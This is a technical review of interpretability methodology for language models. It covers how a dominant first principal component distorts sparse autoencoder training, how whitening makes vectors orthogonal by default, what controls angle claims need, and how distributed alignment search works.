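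Alternatively, the whitened SAE may devote features to directions the model barely uses, like x₂ in network A. A concept can be easy to decode along such a direction, so probing scores would rise while splicing results got worse. To address this, the authors suggest combining whitening with denoising or training on the model's final loss.

The benchmark scores fit either account because none of them shows whether the model ignores the features that whitening added. One could test this by converting the features with no close match in the unwhitened dictionary to the original coordinates, then comparing the effect of ablating them with the effect of ablating random directions of equal variance. If the new features had no more effect than the random directions, the second account would be better.

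Whitening improved Qwen-2.5-7B's reconstructions by the measure that matters most, the model's loss when it runs with them, so whitening does not always reduce fidelity. The improvement is due to how the model's variance is distributed.

### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

In the middle layers of ten language models, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. Early MLP blocks produce them, and the tokens that carry them receive a large share of attention in later layers.

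PC1 develops during training and later layers depend on it, so it is not an artefact of the analysis. In Pythia-160M, it accounts for about 93% of the variance at layer 4 after training, but only 4% to 5% in untrained copies. Replacing the PC1 component with its mean raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to random directions raised it only to 2.59. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the component with its mean at the same token position did almost no harm, so in those models it mostly carries information about position.

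A direction this large distorts the usual measure of reconstruction. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_rest.

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and FVU_rest is about FVU_total / (1 − w₁). For Qwen, w₁ is 0.99888 and the total FVU is 0.00037. The SAE explains 99.96% of the total variance but leaves about 33% (0.00037 / 0.00112) of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

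The second distortion affects which features look important. Delisle and Tan trained Top-K SAEs from several random starting points and ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they zeroed each one. They counted a feature as shared between runs if its decoder column had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder column in another run. In GPT-2, 46.6% of all features were shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 features that raised the loss most when zeroed.

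The explanation is that PC1 has no unique sparse decomposition. Let v be the unit vector along PC1, and suppose an activation is exactly av, with a > 0. Pick any unit vector u perpendicular to v and any angle θ below 90 degrees, and define

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u,  d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

Activating both features at a / (2 cos θ) reconstructs av exactly, because their u components cancel. A single feature along v can also reconstruct it. Top-K limits the number of active features but not the size of their activations, so every choice of u and θ gives the same loss, and each training run can produce a different one.

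These features cancel in the way that makes single-feature ablations misleading. Ablating one of the two leaves a squared error of a² tan²θ / 4 outside PC1, which is about eight times the squared length of the activation when θ = 80 degrees.

Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its active dictionary, and at most 2.6% of a model's tiles were shared between runs. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with PC1, so almost none were left to represent the rest of the activation.

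In the example, the two activations add up to a / cos θ, which is smallest when both features point along v. If this account is right, penalizing the size of activations should therefore make the runs agree. Adding such a penalty to GPT-2's Top-K SAEs raised the proportion of the top 50 features shared between runs from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the error outside PC1 each changed by less than 1%. ReLU SAEs, which already have such a penalty, shared 95% to 100% of their top 50 in every model tested. In GPT-2, the penalty increased the number of partly aligned features from 65 to about 1,300 rather than replacing the tiles with one clean feature, but different runs now mostly found the same partly aligned features.

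### Taking PC1 out before training

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy called PC1 bypass. It subtracts the PC1 component from each centred activation, trains the SAE on the remainder, and adds the component back to the reconstruction. The later layers still receive PC1, but the SAE no longer has to reconstruct it.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | FVU outside PC1, standard → bypass | Rise in loss from splicing, standard → bypass | Top 50 shared, standard → bypass |
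|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.330 → 0.218 | 0.115 → 0.065 | 6% → 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.141 → 0.137 | 0.081 → 0.074 | 5.5% → 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.255 → 0.243 | 0.089 → 0.086 | 39.5% → 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.227 → 0.223 | 0.108 → 0.097 | 6% → 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.208 → 0.206 | 0.089 → 0.084 | 87% → 93.5% |

Reproducibility improves greatly wherever PC1 dominates, but reconstruction improves greatly only for Qwen. Bypass uses one extra number per token, the PC1 coefficient. With the SAE reduced to 63 features to compensate, Qwen kept 99% of its reconstruction gain, and the three other models tested kept 68% to 80% of theirs.

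Researchers with an existing SAE can get most of the improvement in the ranking without retraining, by excluding features whose squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This removed at most 4% of the dictionary, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 were shared.

A test on subject–verb agreement suggests that the corrected rankings also contain more useful features. Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and copied their values from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit counted as a success if the model switched between "is" and "are", and if copying from a sentence that differed only in another noun changed nothing. With the standard ranking, no edits succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. The success rates on those models were 9%, 32% and 4% when the tiles were excluded, and 7%, 38% and 2% with bypass. On Gemma-2-2B, where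 PC1 is less dominant, all three methods succeeded about 64% of the time. These results matter more than the sharing rates, because a feature can recur in every run without affecting the model's output.

Bypass did not improve every measure. Sharing across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%, and sparse probing results changed by less than a percentage point. With bypass, descriptions of the top features predicted their activations better in GPT-2, Qwen and three Pythia models but worse in Llama and Gemma-2-2B.

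The size of the problem also depends on how researchers prepare the text. Delisle and Tan used sequences of at most 128 tokens, so first tokens were much more common than in long documents. For a released Pythia-160M SAE, PC1's share of the variance fell from 88% with 128-token sequences to 33% with packed sequences of 2,049 tokens, and the ratio of the error outside PC1 to the total error fell from 8.1 to 1.5. Leaving out the first token reduced PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama and to 4% in GPT-2, but in Qwen it stayed at 99.7%. PC1's share therefore depends on both the model and the sampled tokens, and a whitening map fitted on short texts will shrink PC1 more than one fitted on long texts.

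The same problem appears in crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations, such as those of two layers or two checkpoints, from one set of features. Delisle and Tan trained them on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B. Runs shared 3% to 4% of their top 50 features, but 83% to 93% when PC1 was bypassed in both inputs. Scaling each input separately did not help, which is to be expected, because multiplying a whole vector by one number leaves PC1 as dominant as before.

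One pair consisted of two copies of the same activations. Doubling PC1 in one copy raised the error outside PC1 from 0.366 to 0.445, although nothing outside PC1 had changed. Crosscoders can also give misleading evidence that a feature belongs to only one input. With activations from layers 12 and 16 and a weak penalty on the separate lengths of the two decoder vectors, 21% of features wrote almost only to layer 16, but with a penalty on the vectors' combined length, no features belonged to one layer alone.

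### Whitening that mostly shrinks PC1

Delisle and Tan also compared bypass with PCA whitening. They appear to have computed the training error in whitened coordinates, and they converted the reconstructions back before measuring anything. Each method in the table uses 64 numbers per token, so bypass uses 63 features plus the PC1 coefficient.

| Model | Total FVU: standard, whitened | FVU outside PC1: standard, whitened, bypass | Loss: standard, whitened, bypass |
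|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.00040, 0.00096 | 0.323, 0.196, 0.202 | 2.505, 2.465, 2.465 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0043, 0.0049 | 0.137, 0.134, 0.134 | 4.114, 4.136, 4.116 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091, 0.0095 | 0.221, 0.218, 0.219 | 3.196, 3.202, 3.184 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.044, 0.049 | 0.198, 0.200, 0.195 | 3.042, 3.041, 3.036 |

On Qwen, a researcher who looked only at explained variance would have rejected the better SAE. Whitening lowered the loss and reduced the error outside PC1 by 39%, even though the total error rose to 2.4 times its former value. The error outside PC1 now makes up only about 0.00024 of the total 0.00096, and the other three quarters lies along PC1. That PC1 error is less than 0.1% of PC1's variance, and the better reconstruction of everything else outweighed any harm it did.

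It would be easy to cite the Qwen result as evidence for equalising all directions, but the regularising constant rules this out. Delisle and Tan set ε to 10⁻⁴ times λ₁, the variance along PC1. All the other directions together have a variance of

(0.00112 / 0.99888) λ₁ ≈ 0.00112 λ₁ ≈ 11ε.

At most 11 of the other 3,583 directions can therefore have a variance above ε, and at most about 112 can exceed ε/10. Whitening divides each coordinate by √(λ + ε), which is nearly √ε when λ is much smaller than ε. So it multiplies at least 97% of the other directions by factors within 5% of one another, which barely changes their relative sizes.

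PC1 is divided by about √λ₁, which is 100 times √ε, so the main effect is to shrink PC1 a hundredfold relative to nearly every other direction. Exact whitening would give the 3,584 coordinates a total variance of 3,584, but here the total is at most about 12. Bypass removes PC1 entirely and gives almost the same error and loss, as one would expect if shrinking PC1 were what helped. Dividing PC1 by 100 and leaving every other direction alone would test this explanation directly.

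On GPT-2, the same choice of ε whitens more. The other 767 directions have an average variance of about 0.4ε, so those with higher variance shrink noticeably relative to those with lower variance. The error outside PC1 was the same as with bypass, but the loss was 0.02 higher. Either the small error along PC1 raised the loss, or whitening moved the remaining error into directions that later layers use more. Restoring the exact PC1 component to the whitened reconstruction would show which. Either way, the GPT-2 result doesn't support whitening by default.

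### Normalising or discarding large activations

Many SAE projects deal with large activations by rescaling or removing them before training. The mildest method divides every activation by the same number. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, uses a number that gives the activations a mean squared length of 1, so the same training settings work at different layers. After training, the researchers fold this number into the SAE's weights, so users can apply the SAE to raw activations. This scaling preserves the relative sizes of activations across directions and tokens, and every feature keeps its direction.

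Normalising each token separately is a bigger change. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), which trains one SAE on activations from several layers, the input for each token is

x̃ = (x − m) / (s + ε),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that token's own coordinates. The reconstruction error is also in normalised units, and the method stores m and s so that it can undo the step. No single matrix does the same thing to every token. Adding a decoder column d to x̃ adds (s + ε)d to x, so a steering strength that suits an ordinary token will be far larger in the original units on a token with a massive activation.

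Per-token normalisation can also change how good an SAE looks. For OpenAI's released GPT-2 SAE, Delisle and Tan found that the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error in the original coordinates, but only 1.03 times in the normalised ones. In normalised units an extreme token counts about as much as any other, so PC1 no longer dominates the average. One argument for the normalised figure is that each block of GPT-2 normalises the stream before reading it. But the skip connection carries the original vector forward, and a reconstruction spliced into the model has to be restored to full size.

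This kind of normalisation helps some models and not others. In Delisle and Tan's own SAEs, it slightly improved Gemma-2-2B but raised GPT-2's loss from 4.114 to 4.129 and Qwen's from 2.505 to 2.656. Qwen's result was worse than the result of training on the raw activations, which include the massive values.

A third approach is to discard extreme tokens. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which presents SAEs for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, filtered out activations with very large norms, which in two of the models came mostly from first tokens. It doesn't give the norm cutoff. Delisle and Tan ran one of these SAEs (for layer 7 of Qwen3-8B) on all tokens and got an FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the mean. Removing the 0.8% of tokens with the largest norms reduced the FVU to 0.24.

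They then trained their own SAEs, excluding activations with norms more than ten times the median. On ordinary tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B, these filtered SAEs did slightly better than standard ones. But replacing the activations at every token with the SAEs' reconstructions raised the loss from 4.11 to 5.32 in GPT-2, from 3.04 to 3.77 in Gemma-2-2B, and from 2.50 to 2.87 in Qwen, where the filtered SAE was also worse than the standard one on ordinary tokens. Because later positions attend to the tokens with extreme activations, a bad reconstruction of one can affect predictions throughout the text. When a filtered SAE is run inside the model, the original activations should therefore stay in place at the kinds of tokens excluded from its training.

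### What to report when whitening

A paper that trains an SAE on whitened activations should report:

- the number of activations used to fit the map, the length of the texts, and whether first tokens were included
- PC1's share of the variance, the value of ε, and how many directions have a variance above ε
- the variance of held-out activations along the whitened axes, to show how close to white they are
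- the coordinates in which training computes the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty
- the average number of active features with and without whitening, plus any extra numbers stored per token
- the FVU in the original coordinates, along PC1 and outside it, for all tokens and for ordinary tokens
- the rise in loss over the intact model when the reconstruction is spliced in at every token
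- the same results for an SAE trained with PC1 bypassed or shrunk and nothing else changed.

The comparison with bypass matters most when the first principal component (PC1) accounts for more than about 90% of the variance, because a gain from whitening may then come from that one direction.

A claim about a single feature should come with the feature's reading and writing directions in the original coordinates, the effect of ablating it there, the share of other training runs in which it reappears, and its squared cosine with PC1. If the squared cosine is above 0.01, the ablation should be repeated with only the part of the feature perpendicular to PC1 removed. If removing that part has a large effect, that is a reason to check whether other features normally cancel it.

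## Judging angles and lengths measured after whitening

Researchers also whiten vectors to measure the angles between them. A typical claim is that a language model represents unrelated concepts, such as gender and language, as orthogonal directions. Cosines change under most invertible maps, so the claim is incomplete without the coordinates used to measure the angles. Whitening also makes most pairs of directions nearly orthogonal, whatever they represent.

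### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, study the last step of a language model, where the final activation x gives token y the logit x·γ_y. The reading direction γ_y is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. A concept such as gender then has two representations. One is a difference between rows, for example the row for "queen" minus the row for "king". The other is a writing direction λ. Adding λ to x makes female words more likely without affecting causally separable concepts. Two concepts are causally separable if any value of one can occur with any value of the other, as with gender and language ("king", "queen", "roi", "reine").

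An inner product is causal, in their terms, if all causally separable concepts are orthogonal under it. Park, Choe and Veitch estimate one as

⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀC⁻¹γ′,

where C is the covariance of the rows over the vocabulary. This is the ordinary dot product after whitening the rows with C^(−1/2).

The choice makes sense if the readings for two separable concepts, λ₁·γ and λ₂·γ, are uncorrelated when a token is drawn at random from the vocabulary. In that case, λ₁ᵀCλ₂ = 0. The causal inner product pairs each writing direction with a row difference by γ₁ = Cλ₁, which is the relation between a filter and a pattern in Haufe and colleagues' work. Substituting gives γ₁ᵀC⁻¹γ₂ = 0. The orthogonality therefore depends on the list of tokens, in which a rare word fragment counts as much as "the".

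The whitening preserves the model's function if the final activation changes to match, but so does any other invertible map at this point in the network. The model's outputs therefore give no reason to choose C^(−1/2) over those other maps. Training doesn't determine the ordinary dot product either, as *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) points out, although unrelated concepts in LLaMA-2 are nearly orthogonal under it.

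The 2023 experiments covered concepts defined by word pairs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists male–female, English–French and country–capital among those that came out orthogonal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to categories. Their vector for "animal" should have the same dot product with every animal token and a dot product of zero with every other token. Two predictions follow:

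- **Hierarchy.** Pushing toward "animal" shouldn't change the odds of a mammal against a bird, so the animal vector should be orthogonal to the mammal vector minus the animal vector.
- **Simplices.** If the model can freely vary the probabilities of k exclusive categories, their vectors should be the corners of a simplex, the shape that generalises the triangle and the tetrahedron.

Park and colleagues tested Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, on 957 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The plots agreed with both predictions, but the main text of the paper's first version included no shuffled control.

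### Nonsense categories give the same pictures

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on data where the predictions shouldn't hold. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes three controls:

- Emotion words, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness. Joy came out orthogonal to sadness, where Golechha and colleagues expected opposites to have a negative cosine.
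- Five nonsense categories, each a list of roughly a hundred unrelated objects. These were orthogonal in the same way and formed simplices.
- The original animal categories, but with a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Orthogonality and simplices appeared again.

The emotion words are the weakest of the three controls. Joy and sadness are both emotions and occur in similar sentences, so it isn't clear that their vectors should point in opposite directions. The other two controls are hard to dismiss, because the members of the nonsense categories share no meaning and the random matrix was never trained.

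The simplex prediction is also easy to satisfy. Any k points form a simplex unless they fit in a flat space of fewer than k − 1 dimensions, and random points in 2,048 dimensions almost never do. A plot of a simplex after whitening therefore doesn't show whether the network learned it or it arose by default. Networks may still learn simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on neural collapse, in which training moves a classifier's categories to the corners of a simplex at its last layer.

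### Why whitening produces a regular simplex

When n = d + 1 tokens have centred vectors that span d dimensions, whitening them with their own mean and covariance always gives the same lengths and pairwise angles, regardless of the data. If the rows of Z are the whitened vectors, then each column of Z sums to zero and ZᵀZ = nI.

The d columns, divided by √n, are therefore orthonormal, and they are all orthogonal to the vector **1**, whose n entries all equal 1. Together with **1**/√n they make d + 1 orthonormal vectors in a space of d + 1 dimensions, which is a complete basis. The outer products of a complete orthonormal basis add up to the identity matrix, so

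ZZᵀ/n + **11**ᵀ/n = I, and hence ZZᵀ = nI − **11**ᵀ.

The entries of ZZᵀ are the dot products between tokens, so every token has squared length n − 1 = d, and every two tokens have dot product −1 and cosine −1/d. All pairs are equally far apart, so the tokens form a regular simplex regardless of their meanings or original positions. With d = 2, whitening turns any triangle into an equilateral one, including the long thin triangle with corners (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1).

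Concept directions come out orthogonal too. For four different tokens,

(z₁ − z₂)·(z₃ − z₄) = −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0,

so "king" minus "queen" is exactly orthogonal to "Tuesday" minus "gravel". The same goes for hierarchies. Let a category's vector be the mean of its tokens. If the parent has N tokens, its vector has squared length n/N − 1. Its dot product with the mean of any subset of those tokens is also n/N − 1. The parent is therefore orthogonal to child minus parent in every hierarchy anyone could make up. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues the same point with six tokens in six dimensions, but adds up each category's tokens instead of averaging them, and for sums the parent–child relation fails.

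### When the vocabulary is much larger than the dimension

Whitening gives Gemma-2B's token vectors variance 1 in every direction, though it can't make them a regular simplex because there are 125 times as many tokens as dimensions. For any unit vector u, meaningful or not, the average of (u·z)² over the whitened token vectors z is 1, while their average squared length is d, the number of dimensions. If the tokens have similar lengths, the typical cosine between u and a token is about 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma-2B, the same as for random directions in 2,048 dimensions. Trained vectors that crowd into a narrow cone would have larger cosines before whitening. Whitening removes that difference on average.

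Individual pairs are much less constrained. If u is the direction of "cat", the squared dot products must add up to 256,000 over the vocabulary, and each token that coincides with "cat" contributes 2,048. Up to 124 other tokens could therefore sit exactly where "cat" does, provided all the rest were orthogonal to it. So whitening leaves plenty of room for learned structure, but that structure has to show up as cosines that are not close to zero.

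*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* treats the disagreement as a question of which inner product supports the orthogonality claim. Naming the inner product is necessary, but it doesn't settle this case, because the nonsense categories are also orthogonal under C⁻¹.

### What the shuffled controls add

The ICLR 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper moves the simplex proof to an appendix and adds a control that shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens. After shuffling, "dog" might have the vector that was "Tuesday"'s, but the set of vectors is unchanged. The paper doesn't cite Golechha and colleagues, but its new results answer part of their objection.

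The best of these results comes from a held-out test, which estimated each category's vector from 70% of its tokens and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where category members should score 1 and other words 0. Held-out members scored near 1 in the trained model and near 0 after shuffling. A list of unrelated objects can't pass this test, because some of its items don't predict the rest.

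Shuffling also changed the cosines between siblings. If the mammal and bird vectors both contain the animal vector, they should have a substantial cosine, and in the trained model they did. After shuffling removed the meaning from the data, siblings were nearly orthogonal.

There is weaker evidence that a parent category's vector is orthogonal to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. When the researchers estimated vectors from all of a category's tokens, shuffled data also showed this orthogonality, which they attribute to the child's tokens being a subset of the parent's. They then estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of tokens. The cosine stayed near 0 in the trained model but fell to about −0.2 after shuffling, and they conclude that the orthogonality reflects meaning.

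The lost overlap can account for the −0.2 by itself. The parent's sample now contains only about 70% of the child's sampled tokens. If the vectors are means of random tokens, and the parent category is r times as large as the child, the expected cosine is roughly

−0.3 / √(r − 0.4),

which is −0.2 when r is about 2.7. The trained model avoids this drop if different samples of mammals give similar vectors, and the held-out test had already shown that they do. The 70% control is therefore further evidence that the categories are real, more than a separate test of the angle.

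Another control replaced the parent with a random category, and the cosine moved far from zero. Park and colleagues take this to mean that high dimensionality alone doesn't explain their result. But if a category c and the random parent p are orthogonal and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71. The control would therefore give a value far from zero even if all categories were orthogonal by default.

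By their calculation, adding the animal-minus-plant direction to the final activation raised the logits of animal tokens relative to plant tokens by 5.1 on average, and changed those of reptile tokens relative to mammal tokens by only −0.06. This is a better kind of claim than one about angles, because the change in a logit is a product of a reading direction and a writing direction, and every invertible map preserves that product. But the standard deviation across mammal–reptile pairs was 1.2, enough to change the odds within a pair by a factor of more than three. Park and colleagues also estimated these vectors from the same tokens they tested, without a shuffled comparison, so made-up categories might give similar results.

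Park and colleagues found that parent–child orthogonality fails if they only centre the vectors and don't whiten them. The orthogonality therefore depends on both the trained rows and C⁻¹. They add that whitening the unembedding explains only the final layer's geometry, and that the geometry of the internal layers remains an open question. Whitened angles reported at layer 12 use a different covariance, and the argument from the vocabulary no longer supports that choice.

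Later work with the causal inner product can be read in the same way. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) studies 28 contrasts between pairs of languages in three models and reports that the contrasts are largely separable, that the exceptions follow linguistic similarity, and that families such as Germanic and Romance look like simplices. The separability and simplices are close to what nonsense categories would give. The exceptions are more interesting because shuffling the vocabulary should not put related languages closer together.

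### Raw cosines can mislead too

Cosines measured in the original coordinates can also be misleading. In 2021, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three "rogue" dimensions often dominate cosine similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that these weren't the dimensions that mattered most to the models' behaviour. For example, the vectors (100, 3, 4) and (100, −3, −4) have a cosine of 0.995 even though their second and third coordinates have opposite signs. They largely corrected the problem by rescaling each coordinate to variance 1. PC1 dominates SAE training in a similar way.

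Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus proved in 2024 that cosines can even be arbitrary in recommender models that predict a rating as the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Multiplying one coordinate of every item by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every user by 10 changes no prediction. But, as in the running example, it can change the cosine between two items from 0 to 0.980 or −0.980, depending on which coordinate is rescaled. If training penalises only the size of the predictions, all these versions have the same training loss.

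The same freedom exists inside attention heads, which compare "query" and "key" vectors by dot product. Without rotary position encoding, multiplying the keys by any invertible matrix leaves these dot products unchanged if the queries are multiplied by its inverse transpose. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* discusses KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines with one another. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function. The cosines between keys therefore don't describe that function, though KeyDiff may still work well in practice.

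A small angle between two concepts doesn't necessarily mean that they interfere, either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different features can have almost parallel writing directions, and that a single feature's reading and writing directions can be almost orthogonal. For example, the writing directions (10, 1) and (10, −1) from the running example are almost parallel, but the reading directions (0.05, 0.5) and (0.05, −0.5) each give 1 on their own feature and 0 on the other. The paper also proves that neither is possible if all the vectors have lengths near 1, in which case different features must be nearly orthogonal.

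Whitening can be the right correction when a few high-variance directions inflate a score. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tested whether image models represent a picture as a sum of one vector per concept, such as shape, colour and position. For this reason, they measured the share of variance the sum explains (R²) after whitening. If one direction has variance 100 and another has variance 1, a sum that explains all of the first and none of the second scores 0.99 before whitening and 0.50 after it. The whitened scores were 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, so the models fit the hypothesis only partly.

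They also measured the angles in a randomly initialised model, a control that could have failed. The average similarity between the directions of different concepts was 0.32 in that model and 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models. Training had therefore moved the concepts towards orthogonality, whereas Golechha and colleagues found orthogonality in untrained weights as well. Models with a higher whitened R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations of concepts, which links the geometry to the models' performance.

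### Lengths after whitening

The squared length of a whitened vector is easy to misread as the strength of a concept or as a measure of how probable an input is. The second reading arises because whitened coordinates look roughly Gaussian, and for a true Gaussian, half the squared length is the negative log-probability density, up to a constant. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, tested this on six image encoders, including several versions of CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space.

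Before whitening, the 95 highest-variance directions of one CLIP model's 768 account for 66% of the average squared length. Afterwards they account for 12%, or 95/768, because every direction now has the same variance. Whitened length therefore mostly reflects the 673 directions in which the encoder's output varies least. Long whitened vectors belonged to unusual images. Across encoders, whitened length had an average correlation of 0.80 with an image's distance from its nearest neighbours, while raw length tended to correlate negatively with that distance.

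Ranking inputs by their whitened length is useful for detecting odd ones, but the probabilities calculated from those lengths are badly wrong. About 31% of images exceeded a cutoff that only 1% would exceed if the vectors were Gaussian. Ahnouch and Elaachak fix this by setting cutoffs from the observed distribution of lengths.

They also found that whitening guaranteed a match between theory and measurement that an earlier paper had reported as evidence. Whitening a sample with its own covariance forces the average squared length to equal d, so the variance of the lengths must equal d minus the square of their mean. The earlier paper computed its "theoretical" spread from the measured mean in this way, so it would have matched the measured spread for any data. The actual Gaussian prediction was 0.71, and the measured spread for images was 3.94.

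Fitting the whitening and measuring on the same data can also hide real structure. When Ahnouch and Elaachak fitted the whitening on half the images and measured the other half, they found a correlation of −0.45 between an image's length and its alignment to the leading principal component. For captions, the correlation was −0.27. When they fitted the whitening on the same data they measured, the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.06.

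Means and covariances can't distinguish one set of whitened axes from another, so a method that looks for special axes has to use other properties of the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) picks the rotation of the whitened data whose coordinates are least Gaussian. This method also needs a control. Ahnouch and Elaachak built artificial data with CLIP's covariance and distribution of whitened lengths but with random directions. Its coordinates had an excess kurtosis of about 0.25 (a Gaussian has 0) in every basis they tried, although no axis was special. An ICA axis is therefore only interesting if it is less Gaussian than the best axis ICA finds in such artificial data.

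### Controls for an angle claim

The right control depends on the claim, because each has a different default:

| Claim after whitening | What to expect with no learned structure | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts are orthogonal | Cosines of about 1/√d | Nonsense categories of the same sizes, and a comparison with related concepts |
| A parent is orthogonal to child minus parent | Near zero if the child's tokens are a subset of the parent's | Shuffled vectors, with parent and child estimated from separate tokens |
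| Categories form a simplex | Nearly always true in high dimensions | Whether held-out tokens fall near the right corner |
| Training produced the geometry | Often the same in random weights | An untrained copy put through the whole procedure |
| An input has an unusual length | An average squared length of d | Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, and whitening fitted on other inputs |

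In the second row, using separate tokens means splitting the parent's tokens in half, then estimating the parent from one half and the child from its own tokens in the other. When the two estimates share no tokens, shuffled data should give a clearly negative cosine, and the size of the drop no longer depends on how many tokens two random samples happen to share.

A paper should also give the cosine in the original coordinates, state which vectors it used to compute the covariance, and show how the result changes with the regularising constant. If the result holds only under one choice, the paper should state that choice in its claim.

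The last check is to intervene on the model. If two concepts are supposed to be independent, pushing along one's writing direction should leave the other's readout unchanged on every token, not only on average. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) found that how close semantic directions are affects steering in practice. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) found that angles gave selective control over predictions mainly in late layers, so a test at one layer shouldn't replace tests at the others.

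## Judging subspaces found by a learned rotation

Researchers fit a whitening map to activations alone, so intervening on the model is an independent test of whatever they find with it. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the matching task in the first section, learns a rotation from interventions, so the rotation depends on how the later layers respond. But DAS training rewards successful swaps, so a successful swap is weaker evidence for a subspace found by DAS than for a whitened feature.

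### How distributed alignment search works

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced the method to find variables that a network spreads over many neurons. It has five steps:

1. Propose an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable. In the matching task, where the answer is true if two pairs are both equal or both unequal, the variables could be "the left pair is equal" and "the right pair is equal".
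2. Choose a layer, and the number k of rotated coordinates that should hold each variable.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input. Rotate both activations, copy the k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm to get a predicted answer.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent until the two answers agree as often as possible, leaving the network's weights fixed.

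If the rows of U are the k chosen axes, the swap turns the base activation into

h* = h_base + UᵀU(h_source − h_base),

and training minimises

Σ CE(network's output from h*, algorithm's answer after the same swap).

The sum runs over pairs of inputs, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm produce the same output.

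A tiny network shows why the rotation can matter. It computes "p and q" by rotating its two inputs by 20 degrees and outputs true if the two hidden values sum to more than 1.8. If we copy p from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1), the output should change from false to true. Copying the first hidden neuron gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the output stays false. If we first undo the 20-degree rotation, the first coordinate is p itself, and copying it gives the correct output.

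Geiger and colleagues then trained a three-layer network on the matching task, with random vectors as the objects. These are the IIA scores for layers of 16 neurons and eight coordinates per variable, where guessing would score about 0.50:

| Proposed intermediate variables | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Left equality only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
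| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Both equalities, best groups of neurons without rotation | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the training data and are the best of three runs. The third row removes much of this concern, since the same fitting procedure failed to match a different algorithm under the same conditions. The rotation therefore can't fit an arbitrary algorithm in a network of this size.

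Even a perfect score doesn't establish which variable a subspace encodes. Geiger and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. At layer 9, a subspace for "the first word implies the second" scored 1.00. But a second rotation could split that subspace into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so swapping the "relation" had really meant swapping both words' identities. In the matching task, the same check on the left-equality subspace scored only 0.51, which suggests that the network there stores the relation without the objects' identities.

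### Causal abstraction as a standard of faithfulness

The theory behind DAS gives a definition of a faithful explanation. An algorithm H is a causal abstraction of a network L, under a translation τ from network states to algorithm states, if

τ(L after intervention i, on input x) = H after intervention τ(i), on input τ(x)

for every input and every intervention the definition covers. In other words, it makes no difference whether one intervenes first and translates afterwards, or the reverse. This is much more demanding than asking the algorithm to give the same answers as the network, because two algorithms with identical answers can respond differently to a swap.

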